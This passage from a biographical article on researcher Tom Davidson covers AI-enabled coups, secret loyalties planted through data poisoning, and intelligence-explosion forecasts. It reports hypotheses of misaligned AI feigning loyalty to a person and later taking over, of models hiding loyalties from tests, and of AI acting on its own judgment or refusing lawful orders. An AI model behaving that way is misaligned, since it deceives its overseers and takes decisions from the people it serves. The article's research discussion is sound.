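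He explained his reasoning to AXRP the next month, although he still called the figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop the most powerful AI, that their leaders would face few effective checks and would want more influence, and that a government could take control of the technology if it tried. Two further conditions seemed less likely than not. Somebody would have to decide to do something egregious, and the attempt would have to work. He gave each of these roughly 40 per cent:

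0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

That is 16 per cent before allowing for the chance that the earlier conditions fail, and he treated the result as roughly 10 per cent. As he talked, he wondered whether it should be higher, because either a company or a president could stage a coup.

The calculation shows which steps he doubted, but it is too imprecise to separate 5 per cent from 20. He gave about the same probability for a takeover by AI itself. That was half his 2023 figure, although the earlier estimate covered the period to 2070 and he gave no date for the newer one. He thought China and Russia were at greater risk of a leader using AI to gain complete control, since their leaders already have so much power. He concentrated on the United States because it was ahead in AI and whoever controlled it might go on to dominate other countries.

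Davidson thinks a coup probably won't happen, mainly because power is still widely spread. Almost everyone who has some would lose out in a coup, so they have good reason to agree on safeguards while they can still insist on them.

### Objections and replies

Many people find it hard to imagine a modern executive or politician attempting a coup. Davidson thought this was partly because coups in countries like the United States have no chance of success, so anyone who considers one can only get into trouble. He thought more people might consider it if AI made success possible. He also cited Volkswagen as a case where a sizeable group in an ordinary company cooperated on something plainly illegal, presumably by small steps. Its engineers designed software that recognised emissions tests and made cars run more cleanly during them.

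Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that potential victims would have AI advisers too. Davidson agreed that this would help, but thought those advisers could be 6 to 12 months behind the best systems, which might be a long time if progress was fast. Politicians might also ignore the advice. And if all the advisers had the same secret loyalty, more of them would not help.

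Filan suggested that the proposed safeguards could make countries too stable, because the AI would always follow the law. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. The law is also often unclear. Filan joked that he was only 90 per cent sure the US Air Force was constitutional, since the constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force.

Davidson had previously thought that a sensible version of today's law would leave enough room for change. He now conceded that it might lock in too much, and said he had not thought much about how often breaking the law had led to good results. He suggested that in unclear cases AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Without this condition, the AI would help with a coup that the judges supported. Filan noted that "good faith" is hard to define. Davidson's stronger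 point was that there is no neutral choice. If California declared independence, an automated army would have to respond somehow, and its designers would have determined that response in advance, even if unintentionally.

The remaining objections concern misaligned AI. People who expect alignment to be very hard may think AI will seize power before any human can use it to do so. Davidson replied that a misaligned system could pretend to be loyal to an ambitious person, help that person gain power, and take over later. In that case, measures against coups would also make an AI takeover harder.

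Filan also argued that a company able to give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI was secretly disloyal to the company. Davidson disagreed, because a model taught to pass outsiders' tests might still fail more advanced tests that the company had kept from it. But he conceded that a company would probably have to spread its AI through the armed forces quickly to carry out a coup, and that leaders who were seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that.

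Solving alignment would not remove the risk of AI-enabled coups, because a perfectly obedient AI system is what a would-be autocrat needs. Davidson ranked coups second to AI takeover in importance, but thought extra work on them was more valuable because so few people were doing any.

### Data poisoning and the response from AI companies

In the 2025 interviews, Davidson repeatedly asked technical researchers to study secret loyalties as a contest in which one team tries to hide a loyalty in a model and another tries to find it. The researchers would vary what each team could see or change. If, for example, loyalties proved hard to hide without tampering with the last stage of training, companies would know to guard that stage most closely.

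On 7 January 2026 he published a research agenda called *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change its behaviour, which is one way to plant a secret loyalty.

It is harder to establish whether his work has changed what AI companies do. In April 2025 Davidson believed Anthropic and Google DeepMind already planned to add safeguards on their own employees' use of AI as it became more capable. Those plans came before the report on coups, so they are not evidence of its influence. In July he told the Future of Life Institute that, as far as he knew, no outside organisation was yet working to certify that a company's models were free of secret loyalties.

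## Research on the speed of AI progress and on AI character, and his present role

Davidson fears that a few people could monopolise the most powerful AI, partly because he thinks AI progress could speed up sharply. If progress became ten times faster, a company's six-month lead over its rivals would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. Much of his work at Forethought has gone into forecasting this speed-up.

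His 2023 takeoff model combined spending, chips and algorithms. At Forethought he focused on the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI software sharply accelerates AI progress without more or better chips. A better algorithm can go into use almost immediately, and outsiders may not notice, whereas new chips take years because they require building factories and data centres.

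### Whether progress would accelerate

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson asked what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI researchers. More efficient software would let the same chips run more of these AI systems, which would improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

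Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months, and that twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are twice as many researchers, so it also lasts six months. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work, so it lasts a year, and the one after that lasts two. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work and lasts a little over four months. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, and concluded that r could well be high enough for progress to accelerate.

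One objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a million AIs doing research share the chips that a thousand people used before, each gets a thousandth as much for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought in April 2025, Davidson called this one of the strongest objections, but he still thought there was a good chance that limited computing power would slow the process only in its late stages. Interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, give this view some support. The human researchers interviewed thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them down by only 40 per cent. However, they were guessing about a situation none of them had been in, and the cut for each AI could be far larger than tenfold.

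### How fast and how far

Davidson next wrote *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) with Tom Houlden. They imagined an AI company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour, but the same computing power.

Davidson and Houlden expected software progress to become between 2 and 32 times faster straight away, with a median of 8. One of their sources was a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers averaged a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress. The pair assumed that software had recently produced half of all progress, so software would have to improve ten times as fast to produce that speed-up on its own.

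For r they used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gave a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump. They also assumed that software has a limit, between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient as the first fully automated system, and that r would fall steadily to zero as software approached it. Many runs of the model with varied inputs gave these probabilities:

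| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

With computing power constant, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. At eight times the recent speed, that takes nine months, even without further acceleration. The 60 per cent in the top row therefore depends heavily on the initial jump. The evidence for that jump is mostly researchers' guesses and a simple economic model. Ten years of overall progress would take two and a half years at the same speed, so reaching it sooner requires either a bigger jump or sustained acceleration.

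Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three took it to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The forecast progress would start from AI that already matched the best human experts at AI research. Even so, the forecast is less extreme than that of Bostrom, who had found a transition of days or weeks plausible. Davidson and Houlden called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and did not put much faith in the specific numbers.

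The most uncertain input in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is the limit on how far software can improve. The paper estimates that AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person does. Its estimate of further gains was largely guesswork, based on asking people how far learning could improve on the brain. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one author agreed that the true uncertainty was far greater than the model allowed, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Finnveden had made a similar point.

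A later criticism, in the opposite direction, concerned an estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain. The estimate uses a rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data, which DeepMind researchers worked out with a language model called Chinchilla. If the rule held for brains, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. On 5 October 2026 Forethought published *Humans Are Not Chinchillas*, which revisited the 2025 paper. The next month James Tillman, a research fellow there, explained his doubts about the estimate to Davidson in the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*. If Tillman is right, software may have less room to improve, and the long explosions in the bottom row of the table are less likely.

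### Adding the rest of the economy

Davidson returned to explosive economic growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper written with Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. They modelled an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips might help improve software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

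Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This can therefore happen even if returns in software alone are weak, since feedback from other fields and from the wider economy can make up the difference. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI took over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other fields. The simulation still reached a singularity, meaning a date at which the equations give infinite values, within six years.

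Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought that models of this kind make a singularity look too easy to reach. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he pointed out that each new AI system takes time to build and can't help build its successor until it is finished. If each generation always takes three months, only four fit into a year, and progress stays finite however much each generation improves on the last. A singularity requires the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero.

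Training is a large part of that time, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Davidson had written in March 2025 about the need to retrain models, and he and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use some of their efficiency gains to make training faster. Their broad conclusions did not change. Developers can also keep improving a model after training, as Davidson and his co-authors had described in 2023. Ord's argument is compatible with very fast progress. If AI became ten times as efficient in each of four generations within a year, it would be 10,000 times as efficient by the end of that year.

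### The joint paper of September 2026

In September 2026 Davidson and Eth co-wrote a paper for policymakers with 20 others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argued that governments should urgently prepare for that possibility. The co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

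For r they used estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who had compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Using the average of the underlying figures, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings would take

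4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress, but it also leaves out the initial jump that Davidson and Houlden expected. The result is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because in two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval for r includes values well below 1, at which progress would fade.

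These estimates may also be too high. Some algorithms, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Because training runs kept growing, some of the apparent improvement in software came from more computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepted this objection in late November but thought the correction was probably small.

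He illustrated it with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had run the new algorithms with only the 10²⁵ operations used for its 2025 model, the old ones could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of only 2.5 times. Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, so this correction would lower the estimate by about a quarter. An r of 1.9 would stay well above 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. Even a small correction could therefore determine whether r is above 1, and Davidson urged AI companies to publish the real figures.

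Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead considered the share of research tasks AI can do separately from how efficiently it does them, because he doubted that enough mediocre AI researchers could replace one brilliant person. Both have to improve fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, and he measured each by a number that must exceed 1. His central estimates were 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations, and he calculated that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty.

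Chan and colleagues were more cautious about computing power than Davidson had been in April 2025. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this on their own, because they would reduce the computing power needed for training runs and experiments to the same degree. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, so experiments may not have to grow that much.

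Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expected the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research offers similarly quick feedback, but biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. In a Forethought article published on 8 September 2026, Davidson concluded that data bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. His conclusion is more convincing for AI research than for work in general, so AI might become extremely good at improving software well before it became equally good at medicine.

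Much of the missing evidence is inside AI companies, so Chan and colleagues wanted governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide their research spending between people and computing power. They also suggested preparing ways to slow the process down, such as limits on how fast AI capabilities may increase and the means to pause particular work in a data centre. Governments would also need emergency plans in advance, because they could not make them quickly enough once an explosion had begun. The researchers warned that if the power to slow research were badly designed, a government could abuse it to hold back every company except a favoured one.

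### Evidence from Anthropic

Chan and colleagues cited figures published by Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

These figures support Davidson's premise that AI can take over a growing share of AI research. They do not measure r, which determines whether progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over the research, because people at Anthropic still do much of that work. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were reconsidering their timelines in response to a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6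 to 12 months and was calling for a pause.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was much less impressed by Anthropic's figures on automation. He pointed to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need programmers, and where it is unclear how much users have gained. He expected AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, and they would remain the bottleneck.

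If Narayanan is right, the full automation that Eth and Davidson started from may be a long way off. Tadepalli's model partly addresses this, because it requires the share of work that only humans can do to shrink fast enough, but not to reach zero. However, Tadepalli estimated how fast that share shrinks from tests on software and research tasks with known completion times, which are the kind of task Narayanan expects AI to master anyway.

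### AI character

Davidson's main new subject in 2026 was AI character, the values and patterns of behaviour that developers choose to give an AI system. It is closely connected to his work on coups, because the people who design the character of military and government AI decide in advance what it will refuse to do.

In March 2026 Forethought published two articles by Davidson and MacAskill, *The importance of AI character* and *AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial*. The second argues that AI should sometimes act for the benefit of others without being asked. AI that only follows instructions may help with harmful plans that nobody thought to prohibit. The qualification "sometimes" is important because AI that acts on its own view of the common good takes decisions away from the people it works for, and every copy of a system may make the same mistake. In April Davidson published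 another article, on how AI should behave when it advises people on important decisions. A similar problem arises there because an adviser can influence a decision without making it.

In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, published on 28 October, he examined situations in which every option has a serious downside. In one, described in Forethought's newsletter, the US military has automated its combat roles, but thousands of officers each control a different part of the force, so nobody can direct all of it without their cooperation. An AI system then receives an order to put the whole force under the control of a single terminal. The order is lawful, and the system has verified that it is genuine.

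If the AI obeys, anyone who controls the terminal, even a thief, could stage a coup. If it refuses, it disobeys a legal order from its legitimate commanders without any evidence that they mean harm. Davidson traced the problem to laws written without such powerful technology in mind. The case exposes a gap in the 2025 proposal that military AI should follow the law, because following the law creates the danger here. He did not offer a solution, and presented the cases as a contribution to the discussion of how powerful AI should behave.

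One reasonable objection is that AI should not settle such a question at all, because a company that trains its AI to refuse lawful orders gains a kind of veto over an elected government. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought the same month, looked instead at how countries control nuclear weapons. They limit how much of the arsenal any one crew can reach, and some safeguards require more than one person to approve an attack. Similar limits on military AI would already have ruled out control from a single terminal before any system received the order. The AI's character matters most where such limits are missing, and Torges noted that commanders often resist rules that constrain them and usually have to agree before those rules can be introduced.

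### Present role

As of late 2026, Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, where he still works on the speed of AI progress and the concentration of power. On 10 November, Forethought released a podcast episode in which he and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to shut rivals out of space. They also discussed whether that lead could make up the difference if China pulled ahead on Earth during a rapid, AI-driven expansion of industry.

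He also comments on other people's research. Tadepalli and Ord both thanked him for help with their papers. Tadepalli nevertheless found an explosion somewhat less likely than Davidson and Houlden had, and Ord thought its most extreme form was harder to reach than models like Davidson's imply.
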